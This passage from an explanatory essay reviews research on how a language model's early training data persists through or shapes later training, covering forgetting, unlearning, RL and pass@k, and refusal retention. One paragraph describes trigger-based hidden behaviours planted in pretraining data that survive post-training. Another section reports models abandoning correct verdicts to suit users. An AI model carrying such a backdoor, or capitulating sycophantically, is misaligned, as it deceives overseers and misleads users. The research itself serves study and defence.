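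Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the colours for each partner during training, so a convention that relies on a particular colour stops working. This raised the average score when different programs played together from 2.5 to 15.3. Also training the programs to predict which cards were playable raised it to 22.1. Twenty people from a board game club averaged 15.8 with the best other-play program and 9.2 with an ordinary self-play program. Learners can still settle on different strategies if several work equally well under the relabelling, so *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a shared rule for choosing among them.

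Initial data can teach a learner the conventions that other players follow. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory but need each other's support. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), which covers the version without messages, reports that self-play from a random start produced superhuman play in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, it led to a strategy incompatible with those of agents trained on human games. Even agents that started from human games could drift away from human-compatible play during self-play. Stopping self-play early helped limit this drift, as did keeping the network that proposes moves fixed.

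Programs that stayed closer to human play did well with people. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes an agent that imitated human games, added search while playing, and ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular website. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a way to limit drift from human conventions during self-play. Its agents played 200 games, each with six people. In a game like Diplomacy, the outcome depends on what the other players expect, so more self-play can't reveal which conventions people use.

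### Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

In reinforcement learning for language models, the score can also come from an outside check, such as a program that runs the model's code or compares its final answer to a maths problem with the known answer. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything it didn't learn in pretraining.

Much of the dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers sample n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

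pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. They then average over the problems.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) has risen from 2% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) has fallen from about 92% to 50%, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

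Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across maths, programming and visual problems, in open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but their starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems at 128 attempts. In a closely tracked run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't extend what it can solve.

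The starting model could have solved some problems by lucky guessing. The answers in AIME, one of the maths competitions Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore read the starting model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Five of the six clear cases included sound reasoning. Results were similar on programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck. Making the trained model's output more varied only partly closed the gap. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised performance at every k they tested.

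Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in 2025 with *ProRL*, which reports more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model beat its starting model at many values of k, including on tasks where the starting model failed on every attempt. The biggest gains came where the starting model was weakest. However, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, so its initial data was unusually rich. Another 2025 paper, *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that a standard training method neglects correct but rare solutions, and that giving those solutions extra reward improves performance at large k. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come partly from the methods they tested.

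*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues in its title, which ends with "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum, or planned order of problems, could plausibly help. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right a tenth of the time, it will succeed once in ten billion attempts, so training on that problem alone would be hopeless. But if easier problems first raise its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time.

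Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could in principle produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the numbers of attempts they used are realistic. In practice, the influence of the initial data depends on whether later training can reach a solution from where the model starts. In the ten-step example, pretraining supplied all the steps, but the model could almost never combine them before the later training.

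### Two mixtures of pretraining data

In most studies, researchers can't tell what their models learned in pretraining, because developers rarely disclose the data. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of data, which included collections of solved maths problems in recognisably different formats. For example, TinyGSM had solutions in simple Python code, and OpenMathInstruct1 used a different style of code. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and tracked which format each model used.

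The models quickly settled on a single format, usually the one that had been most accurate at the start. But two models with slightly different mixtures went in opposite directions:

| Copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining | Main format before reinforcement learning | Main format after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 8 | OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the two models used the formats in similar proportions, and TinyGSM solutions were more accurate in both. Doubling one part of the second model's initial data had barely changed how often it used each format, but after reinforcement learning it ended up using the less accurate one, and its accuracy was lower. This is close to a test of the twins, because the models diverged even though they were trained on the same questions with the same outside check. A questionnaire given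 before that training might not have predicted the difference.

The experiment concerned the format of solutions, not beliefs about the world, and the models had only 150 million parameters. Models with a billion parameters usually ended up writing solutions in ordinary language instead of TinyGSM's code, even with the same pretraining data, so model size also affects the format. Zhao and colleagues consider the second model a failure case. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some variety of formats and reduced accuracy only slightly.

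### Models that set their own problems

A learner can also write its own problems and rely on an outside check only to judge its answers. *Absolute Zero*, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model write short Python programs and inputs. The computer runs each program to get the true output. The model then predicts an output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits some examples. It gets no reward for setting a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward for setting a problem is one minus the model's success rate, so a problem that it solves in a quarter of its attempts gives a reward of 0.75.

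People supply only one trivial practice problem, but the model's ability to write Python and its sense of what counts as a problem come from pretraining. The researchers also chose the three types of task, the reward and the programming language. The computer can confirm that an answer is right, but not that the problems cover everything worth learning. The model gets no feedback on kinds of programs it never generates.

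The project compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which had much more code in its initial data. The coding model began 3.6 points behind on maths tests and finished 0.7 points ahead after self-directed practice. The practice brought the two scores closer, but the coding model gained 4.3 points more from it. The initial data therefore still affected how much each model could learn from the same procedure.

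*R-Zero*, a successor from the same year, applies the idea to maths questions without a computer to check the answers. One copy of a model writes questions, a second copy answers each several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. As the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually right fell from about 79% to 63%. Because the answers still come from the model itself, training on them can reinforce its mistakes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the main constraints on self-improving systems.

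### Contested history and values

Some claims about the port could still be checked against outside evidence, though such checks are slow and few. For example, before archaeologists open a new trench, A and B could each state how likely it is to contain a layer of ash. Digging the trench would then show whose forecast was better.

A trench or a proof checker won't help with a question of value, such as whether a town may flood a village to save its harbour. Developers can instead ask people to grade the answers, or have another model grade them against written criteria. These grades depend on the grader's opinion rather than A's. If A and B learn from the same grader, they may come to agree with the grader and each other even if the grader is wrong. If the grader learned from the same documents as A, the grades aren't really independent.

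Practice on checkable problems might still teach habits of reasoning that carry over to these questions, but the evidence is mixed. Of the two reasoning models discussed earlier, DeepSeek R1 showed relatively little entrenchment, but Qwen3-32B kept its implanted false beliefs. Neither study compared the same model before and after training on checkable problems, so neither can show whether that training made the model more or less likely to give up a belief.

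## What later training overwrites and what it leaves

Wherever A's grades come from, learning from them changes weights that already store its initial data. Whether the old data survives depends on how much it overlaps with the new data. A model with only two weights can show this.

### Two weights

Suppose the model's output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and early training has left A with the weights (1, 1). All later training uses a single example, the input (1, 0) with a target of 0. If training minimises the squared error, the gradient is

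2 × (output − target) × (x₁, x₂)

so each step moves the weights along the direction of the input. The input (1, 0) moves only w₁, which falls from 1 to 0. The error is then zero, and A stops at (0, 1). Its output for the input (0, 1) is still 1, as the early data left it, and more training on the same example would never change that. In general, gradient descent on a linear model leaves the weights unchanged in every direction that the later inputs don't touch.

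If B starts at (−1, −1) and trains on the same example, it ends at (0, −1). A and B now give the same output for (1, 0), but their outputs for (0, 1) still differ by 2.

The result is different if the later example is (1, 1) with a target of 0. A's output starts at 2 and B's at −2, each step changes both weights equally, and both copies end at (0, 0). One shared example closes the whole gap because the copies' weights differed only in the direction that training on it changes. But A's output for (0, 1) also goes from 1 to 0, although no later example used that input. Researchers call a severe loss of old abilities like this catastrophic forgetting, and they have studied it since the 1980s. In a language model, many facts and skills share the same weights, so training on new data can easily disturb unrelated ones.

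Many training set-ups also use weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If each step removes 0.0001 of a weight, half of it is gone after about 6,900 steps and 99.9% after about 69,000. In the first example, A's leftover weight of 1 and B's of −1 would both shrink towards zero, closing the gap between the copies even though neither had learned anything about (0, 1).

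The optimiser that developers most often use for language models shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate (the step size) times a decay setting. With common values of 0.0003 and 0.1, a weight that training doesn't otherwise change would take about 23,000 steps to shrink by half. A fine-tuning run of 500 steps with the same settings would remove only 1.5% of it.

### Measured forgetting

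Real networks do forget early examples. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, planted made-up strings in training data, removed them, and checked how easily an attacker could guess which strings the model had been trained on. In a speech recognition model trained on each string 20 times, the strings became about 330 times harder to guess within 10,000 steps of their removal. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than strings that had never been in the training data. A small language model forgot random strings within 10,000 steps, including some that had appeared 100 times.

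Some examples lasted much longer than others. In an image classifier, a batch of examples repeated ten times was easier to detect after almost 20,000 steps than a batch shown once was after 200. Unusual and difficult examples also faded more slowly. Examples seen just before the developers cut the learning rate tenfold outlasted those seen just after, because every later update was smaller than the ones those earlier examples had produced. For the same reason, a model that studies on its own with small updates would keep more of its initial data. An average forgetting curve can hide much of this variation. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, found that classifiers repeatedly forgot some examples during training and never forgot others, and that the same examples tended to be forgettable for networks of different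 designs.

Facts fade too. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, took half-trained copies of the open model OLMo, resumed their pretraining and slipped in passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each time a passage appeared, the probability of the right answer jumped, and then it sank again as training went on with other text. The fraction of the gain that remained, R, fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps t:

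R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a × log(t₂/t₁)

where a is a constant. Every doubling of the time therefore costs the same amount. If a model retains 60% of a gain after 100 steps and each doubling costs 10 points, it retains 50% after 200 steps, 40% after 400 and 10% after 3,200. On this line, nothing is left after 6,400.

Chang and colleagues infer from this that, however long training lasts, a model learns to state a fact only if the fact recurs before the gain from the previous exposure has disappeared, so that the gains add up. The exact threshold is an extrapolation, but the reasoning applies to A. If the library seldom mentions silt, A's belief might fade even without contrary evidence. If A also trains on its own essays about the port, each one that mentions silt renews the belief.

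Repetition seems to have opposite effects in the two studies because they made different comparisons. Jagielski and colleagues compared many repeats with few, and found that examples repeated more often lasted longer. Chang and colleagues compared ten identical passages with ten paraphrases, and found that models usually lost a larger fraction of what they had learned from the identical passages. The identical passages gave a larger boost at first, but by the end of the experiment the gains were similar. So forty thousand varied documents about silt, like those Slocum and colleagues used to implant false beliefs, should leave a more durable belief than one document copied forty thousand times.

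Those experiments mostly followed facts for a few thousand steps. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) followed ten kinds of planted data through the whole pretraining run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which covered 210 billion tokens. In one test they planted benchmark questions with their answers. Four copies of each question, spread across the whole run, raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. When they planted questions only early in the run, most of the advantage disappeared after roughly 150 billion more tokens of training, but questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect.

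That last effect warrants some caution because questions with the fewest repeats also showed a significant effect at the end, while those with intermediate numbers didn't. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start. They also planted entire batches of ordinary text. The model got better at predicting each batch for about 25 steps after training on it, then slowly returned to the level of a model that had never trained on it.

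### Early data that never fades

In k-means clustering, a single early example can have a permanent effect. The method puts each item in the group with the nearest average, then recalculates the averages. Suppose a learner uses it to sort pottery from the port into two groups by date, and the pottery comes in three equal batches, from 1300, 1350 and 1400. If the middle batch joins the early one, the group averages are 1325 and 1400, and a new pot from 1350 also goes in the early group. If the middle batch joins the late one, the averages are 1300 and 1375, and the new pot goes in the late group. Both groupings are stable, so training on more pottery of the same kind preserves whichever one formed first.

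Jagielski and colleagues built a case like this in which one outlying example decided the arrangement. After the model had trained on more data, an attacker could still tell with 97% accuracy whether that example had been in the initial set. Hebbar and Hubinger suspected that this sort of stable early division might make neural networks path dependent. The case shows that an early influence can survive training on more data, but Jagielski and colleagues constructed it for that purpose, and they didn't find the same thing in large networks.

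Jagielski and colleagues also found that forgetting depends on what the observer knows. An attacker who knew all the other training data and its exact order could replay the run with and without an example and compare the results. On a simple classifier, that attacker could still recognise early examples after dozens more passes through the data, long after an ordinary attacker could not. An early example therefore keeps affecting the weights, but its effect becomes hard to distinguish from that of the random order of later examples. For a simple averaging task, they proved an upper limit on how well anyone without that knowledge could detect the example, and the limit falls in proportion to 1/k after k further steps.

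The twins A and B might never have identical weights, but the difference between them could become smaller than the difference between A and its double, which trained on the same documents with a different random seed.

### Which data moved the model?

Influence measures try to trace a finished model back to particular training examples. Most of them ask how an example affected one chosen behaviour, such as the answer to a test question. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, ask instead how far each update moved the model towards its final weights. If θ_t is the weights before update t and θ* is the final weights, the update's influence is

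‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_{t+1}‖²

or the squared distance before the update minus the squared distance after it. They estimated this from saved checkpoints of models in the Pythia family, and divided each update's influence among the examples in its batch.

In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, average influence peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, hardly any examples pushed the model away from its final weights, but near the end 8 to 10% did. Literary text had relatively more influence early in training, while scientific and technical text gained influence later. The same broad pattern appeared in models of other sizes and with other random seeds. Changing the order of the data affected the pattern slightly more than changing the initial random weights.

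Part of the decline comes from the formula. Suppose a model has one weight that ends at 10. A step from 0 to 1 reduces the squared distance to that final value from 100 to 81 and scores 19, while a step of the same size from 8 to 9 scores only 3. A low score late in training therefore doesn't mean that the model learned little from the data. Low scores at the start must have another cause, such as updates that moved the weights in directions other than toward their final values.

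For the twins, the larger difficulty is that the measure treats the final weights as fixed. If A's initial data had been different, its final weights would have been different too, and an early example that determined which of two sets of final weights A reached could get a low or negative score. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causes and that distance between weights isn't a direct measure of behaviour. Finding out how much an early example matters still requires training a model without it.

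### Lost performance and lost traces

If A can no longer say why the port fell out of use, training may have erased the answer, or A may still have it but no longer produce it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, argue that the second case is common. They trained models on synthetic data and found that the first few updates on a new task could disrupt what they call task alignment, roughly the model's ability to apply its knowledge to the old task, while the knowledge itself often remained. Freezing the lowest layers, so that new training couldn't change them, greatly reduced forgetting in four continual learning settings.

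Suppose a model's answers to 100 old questions all depend on one shared component. If new training disrupts that component, all 100 answers fail, but retraining on a single old question could repair it and restore the other 99. If the new training had overwritten the 100 facts separately, retraining on one of them would restore only that one. A researcher can therefore distinguish the two cases by retraining the model on some of the old facts and testing it on the rest.

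*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a different prompt can restore a lost ability, and that brief training on a few old examples can undo spurious forgetting. It concludes that you can't tell from accuracy at one point in training whether knowledge is gone or only hidden. This is consistent with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that their model kept traces of facts it could no longer use.

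Fast relearning alone doesn't show that a model retained a fact, because a capable model may learn any fact about a harbour quickly, even a new one. The right comparison is with a model that never saw the original documents. If A relearns the silt story from five documents and the other model needs 50, A probably kept something. If both need five, A's fast relearning is no evidence either way about what it remembered.

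Later training on a related subject, such as medieval trade, might also restore A's access to its old documents. A test of whether the gap has closed should therefore include some further training as well as questions.

### Do models revert to their pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Jiaming Ji and colleagues argued more strongly that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning they tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs them. Their theory treats training as data compression. Because pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning, a disturbance should damage the model's fit to the fine-tuning data much more than its fit to the pretraining data. In their experiments, models trained on more examples of a desired behaviour initially lost it faster during later training on examples of the opposite behaviour. The effect was stronger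 in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

If this is right, it matters a great deal whether A and B got their different accounts of the port in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Copies that diverged in fine-tuning would tend to drift back towards their shared pretraining, so the gap between them would shrink, whereas differences from pretraining would tend to return.

One reason for doubt, though, is that training a model on the opposite behaviour pushes it in a particular direction, so it isn't a neutral disturbance. Fine-tuning may also have changed a few easily reversed features of the model, in which case we could infer little from the quick reversal about the amount of pretraining data. Gradient descent uses only the data it is given at the time, so in the two-weight model nothing pulls A back to its earlier weights once training on the old examples has stopped. A better test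 would be to train copies of the model on a large amount of unrelated text and see whether they move towards their pretraining, stay where they are, or go somewhere new.

### Sycophancy across 741 checkpoints

A model's tendency to give in to pressure shows how complicated the influence of its initial training can be. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) define sycophancy as changing an answer to suit a user who has offered no new evidence. They tested 741 checkpoints, from early pretraining to release, across 30 series of open models.

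Their main test used 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another, so that every checkpoint had the same position to defend. A simulated user then stated an opposing opinion, challenged the verdict without giving an opinion, or made a neutral remark. Capitulation is how much more likely the model is to abandon its verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark.

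Most series already capitulated before post-training, but the behaviour started at different points:

| Model | When capitulation rose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Late in pretraining, when instruction data entered the mix | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Apertus v1 8B | Fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Already present at the first checkpoint tested | – | – |

Post-training raised capitulation in some series and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11. This is evidence against the common view that training on people's preferences creates sycophancy, at least in these models.

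Huang and Cai also tried to predict which questions the released model gave in on from the questions each earlier checkpoint gave in on, after allowing for how the checkpoint answered without pressure. A score of 0 means the earlier pattern didn't help at all, and 1 means a perfect prediction. The pretrained models had a median score of 0.03. Fine-tuned checkpoints from two families scored 0.39 to 0.89, and checkpoints after preference training mostly scored higher still.

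Models with the same pretraining could therefore end up with different weaknesses. Hermes-3 and Meta's instruction-trained model both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. On the peanut story, the user's opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of abandoning its verdict from 0.12 to 0.94, but raised the Meta model's only from 0.49 to 0.60. For this behaviour, how much a model yielded overall often came from earlier training, while the details largely came from post-training, the last and smallest part of the initial data. A and B could be equally sycophantic on average but change their minds about different claims when a user or a confident document disagreed.

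The study doesn't show that the influence of pretraining was gone. Its method deliberately removes the part of a model's response to pressure that a checkpoint's answers without pressure can predict, and that part was large. A simple readout of the base models' internal activity also improved the predictions, by 0.07 for the 7B OLMo-3 models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B ones, so the base models may have contained information about later weaknesses that their behaviour didn't show. Because data, objectives and length of training all changed together between stages, Huang and Cai can say when a pattern appeared but not what caused it.

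### Training on one's own samples

The exceptions in that study were five models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning in between. For these, the base model's pattern predicted the final model's much better, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, while fine-tuning usually uses other people's text.

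In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on new tasks with both methods and compared versions that performed equally well on the new task. The versions trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. The best predictor of how much a model forgot was how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's answers.

The reason is easiest to see when a question has more than one correct answer. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with a probability of 0.3, a second correct answer with 0.01, and a wrong answer with 0.69. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers equally, taken to its limit, keeps the two correct answers in their original proportions, at about 0.97 and 0.03. Fine-tuning on a textbook that always uses the second answer moves that answer from 0.01 to 1. Both models now get the question right every time,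 but their KL divergence from the original model is very different:

- after reinforcement learning, log(1/0.31), or about 1.2
- after fine-tuning on the textbook, log(1/0.01), or about 4.6

No model that is always right could diverge less from the original model than the first does. Shenfeld and colleagues found that staying close to the original model, rather than reinforcement learning itself, reduced forgetting. In a small test problem, fine-tuning on correct answers chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

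A self-directed learner that practises on its own answers is less likely to lose its old skills, but it also stays closer to what it learned from its initial data. If A and B both learn mainly this way, each will tend to find the acceptable answer nearest to its own starting point. Learning from the library's text would move them further, and in the same direction if they read the same books, but they would also lose more unrelated knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found a similar trade-off between accumulating knowledge and replacing outdated facts.

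A model that stays close to its base on a new task can still change in other ways, and many small changes can add up, as the loss of entropy in Sumit and colleagues' experiment showed. The scores from the five exceptional models also depended on the test format. One model's score dropped from 0.81 to 0.20 when the prompts used a chat format instead of plain labels. Those models might have resembled their base simply because they had trained on less, or on narrower tasks.

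### Removing early data on purpose

Suppose A concludes that some of its initial documents were forgeries and wants to remove their influence. Machine unlearning is the study of how to do this. The usual standard is that the model should behave like one trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted data. Retraining from scratch meets that standard but takes too much computation for a large model. Many methods therefore use only the unwanted data. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary training update to make the unwanted text less probable.

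Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that methods of this kind can't meet the standard in general, because the result depends on the order in which the model learned its training data. Their proof uses a linear model with more weights than it needs. Two copies train on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Both then undergo gradient ascent on the same unwanted data.

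In the two-weight model, suppose the unwanted input is (1, 0) and the step size is 0.05. An ordinary training step on this input multiplies the difference between the copies' first weights by 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, so shared data brings them together. An ascent step multiplies the difference by 1.1. If the copies start 0.01 apart, they are more than 1 apart after 50 ascent steps. They can't both be close to the same retrained model, so the method has failed for at least one of them. The difference between the copies doesn't change in directions where the unwanted data has no component.

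Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models, of between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on four datasets. They always used the same datasets but moved one of them, a set of polite refusals, to a different place in the order. They then tried to make each model unlearn the refusals. This is how far gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal in Llama 3.1 8B:

| When the model learned the refusals | Fall in log-probability |
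|---|---|
| First | 14.9 |
| Second | 7.2 |
| Third | 8.2 |
| Last | 2.9 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the refusals that the model had learned last were the hardest to remove. The order of training also affected abilities that nobody was trying to remove. In some models, the change in maths accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on when the model had learned the refusals.

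Some copies made almost identical predictions before unlearning but responded to it very differently, so learners such as A and B may give similar answers and still react differently to the same further training. In a separate experiment with six training orders, removing one wording of an answer also made another wording with the same meaning less likely in two of the orders. In the other four, only the exact wording disappeared. Similarly, A could unlearn the sentence "the harbour silted up" and still believe that the port had become too shallow for ships.

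The theorem doesn't cover unlearning methods that also use the data the model should keep, that prepare for removal during the original training, or that have formal guarantees under stronger assumptions. These methods are harder to apply to large models, and to use them A would also need to know which documents had shaped its beliefs.

Deliberately planted material may be especially hard to remove, because ordinary training seldom affects it. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted hidden behaviours in their pretraining data, each tied to an unusual trigger. The finished model showed each behaviour when its trigger appeared and otherwise behaved much as it would have without them. They also cite earlier work in which planted behaviours often survived post-training. This is what we would expect from the two-weight model, since training on text that never contains the trigger should do little to change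 the response to it. Self-directed study has the same weakness, because a learner that doesn't know about a trigger is unlikely to look for it.

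## How early data changes what later training can teach

Yu and colleagues found that models that make almost identical predictions can respond very differently to unlearning, and the same may be true of ordinary study. A's initial documents led it to believe that silt closed the port, but they may also have changed how its weights respond to new training. That change could outlast the belief, so the difference between A and B could disappear and then return once they studied something new.

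### Same answers, different weights

The two-weight model in the last section only adds up its weighted inputs, so two copies that agree on every input must have the same weights. A network with several layers also multiplies weights together, and then copies that always agree can have different weights. In the smallest example, the output for an input x is

u × v × x

Suppose early training left A with u = 1 and v = 1, and B with u = 4 and v = 0.25. Both copies output x for every input x, so we can't tell them apart by their answers.

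Both then train on a single example, the input 1 with a target of 0. The gradient is 2 × (output − target) × v for u, and 2 × (output − target) × u for v. After one step with a step size of 0.01, A's output falls from 1 to 0.96 and B's to 0.68, because B's large u makes its output very sensitive to v. After 1,000 steps, A's output is about 0.02 and B's is practically 0, so their outputs are nearly equal again. But both of A's weights have shrunk to about 0.16, while B's u is still almost 4. If the target now changes to 1, B's output gets halfway there in two steps, while A's takes about 90.

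A has lost plasticity, a network's capacity to keep learning from new data. If both of its weights had reached exactly zero, both gradients would also be zero, and further training could not change A.

### Six branches of one model

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for a hidden difference of this kind in language models. They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, that had trained on 49 billion tokens. From it they made six branches and trained each on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of what the model had already seen. The branches differed only in this final window of pretraining:

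- ordinary web text
- web text that had passed a different filter
- writing about norms and how AI models should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

Every branch then received the same fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. Afterward, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 88.2%. Their scores for following instructions and general ability were also within about a point of each other. A developer who relied on these tests would have considered the two models interchangeable.

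Lu and colleagues next gave all the branches the same preference training (DPO) on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for helpfulness. Nothing in this stage was about refusal, but the models lost a good deal of it anyway. These are the losses in percentage points, averaged over three seeds:

| Set of harmful requests | Web branch | Safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
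| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety branch started slightly behind and finished about seven points ahead. DPO changed both branches' weights by the same relative amount, about 0.17%, so a smaller weight change doesn't explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. Lu and colleagues did not find the mechanism.

The other branches help narrow down the cause. The text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so copying the wording of refusals doesn't explain the result. The mathematical text and the filtered web text gave no consistent protection either. The synthetic educational text is harder to explain, because that branch's final refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety branch's. A model that skipped the final window lost 37.8 points, more than any branch in the table, so extra pretraining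 on ordinary web text also gave some protection.

### How far the result extends

To test whether the safety text had to come last, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the safety text and the filtered web text in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 21 points in the branch trained on the safety text last, and by 36 in the branch trained on it first. Another 500 million tokens of web text was enough to cancel the protection. The experiment is good evidence that a model's history affects how it learns, but the effect came from the most recent pretraining data. If A studied a large library after its initial training, an imprint like this might disappear early on.

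The result also held under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues rewarded the web and safety branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached an accuracy of about 59%, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch. In a second arithmetic task, the branches again learned equally well, and refusal fell by 18.2 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. With Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, preference training reduced refusal by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch, although these two branches were less evenly matched beforehand.

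The protection shrank as the same window became a smaller share of the model's training:

| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of them | Points of refusal saved |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.01% | 0.5 |

The middle figure varied so much between seeds that the true effect could be zero. At 4 trillion tokens, both branches still refused over 99% of AdvBench requests after preference training, so part of the protection may have vanished because there was little loss of refusal to prevent. But a separate test that shortened the window instead gave a similar result. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none.

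The 20 million tokens of false documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant a belief would be 0.0005% of 4 trillion. If the same scaling applied to such documents, A's shelf on the port would change what A believes about the port without much effect on how it learns other things. Lu and colleagues also found no stable differences between the branches in sycophancy or in answers to a set of questions about values, so the effect may be specific to refusal. Some of the retained refusals were undesirable, since the safety branch also refused more harmless requests.

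The safety branch may have remembered its safety text, so the experiment doesn't show that early data can still affect a model that has forgotten it.

### Critical periods

Work on image classifiers had already found early effects that lasted much longer. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a childhood cataract. They trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs, which they blurred for the first part of training by reducing them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained it for 160 more passes through the sharp originals. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high as for a network that had never seen blurred photographs. A shorter period of blur did the most harm around pass 30, and little or none late in training.

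Networks first trained on other kinds of bad data, such as upside-down photographs or shuffled labels, soon recovered almost completely. Random noise did less lasting damage than blur, even though noise contains no information about photographs. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing from noise, but learns from blur that photographs have no fine detail.

They traced the critical period to changes in the network's Fisher information, which measures how much the output changes when the weights change slightly. Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the harm done by blur at each point followed the same curve. A network that saw blur for too long came to depend mainly on its top layer, because the lower layers had no fine detail to process, and it didn't reorganise itself when the sharp photographs arrived. In these experiments, the network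 recovered fully only if the blur ended early. Stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and less abrupt.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the finding in its title. Deep linear networks only multiply and add, like the model with weights u and v, so critical periods don't require anything as complicated as an image classifier.

A's false account of the port seems more like shuffled labels than blur. It attaches a wrong conclusion to ordinary words and concepts, so A should be able to learn the right one later. A learner whose initial data left out a whole kind of structure, such as numerical records, might have more lasting trouble with the tax rolls. But this analogy comes from small image networks, and nobody has tested it on language models.

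### Warm starts

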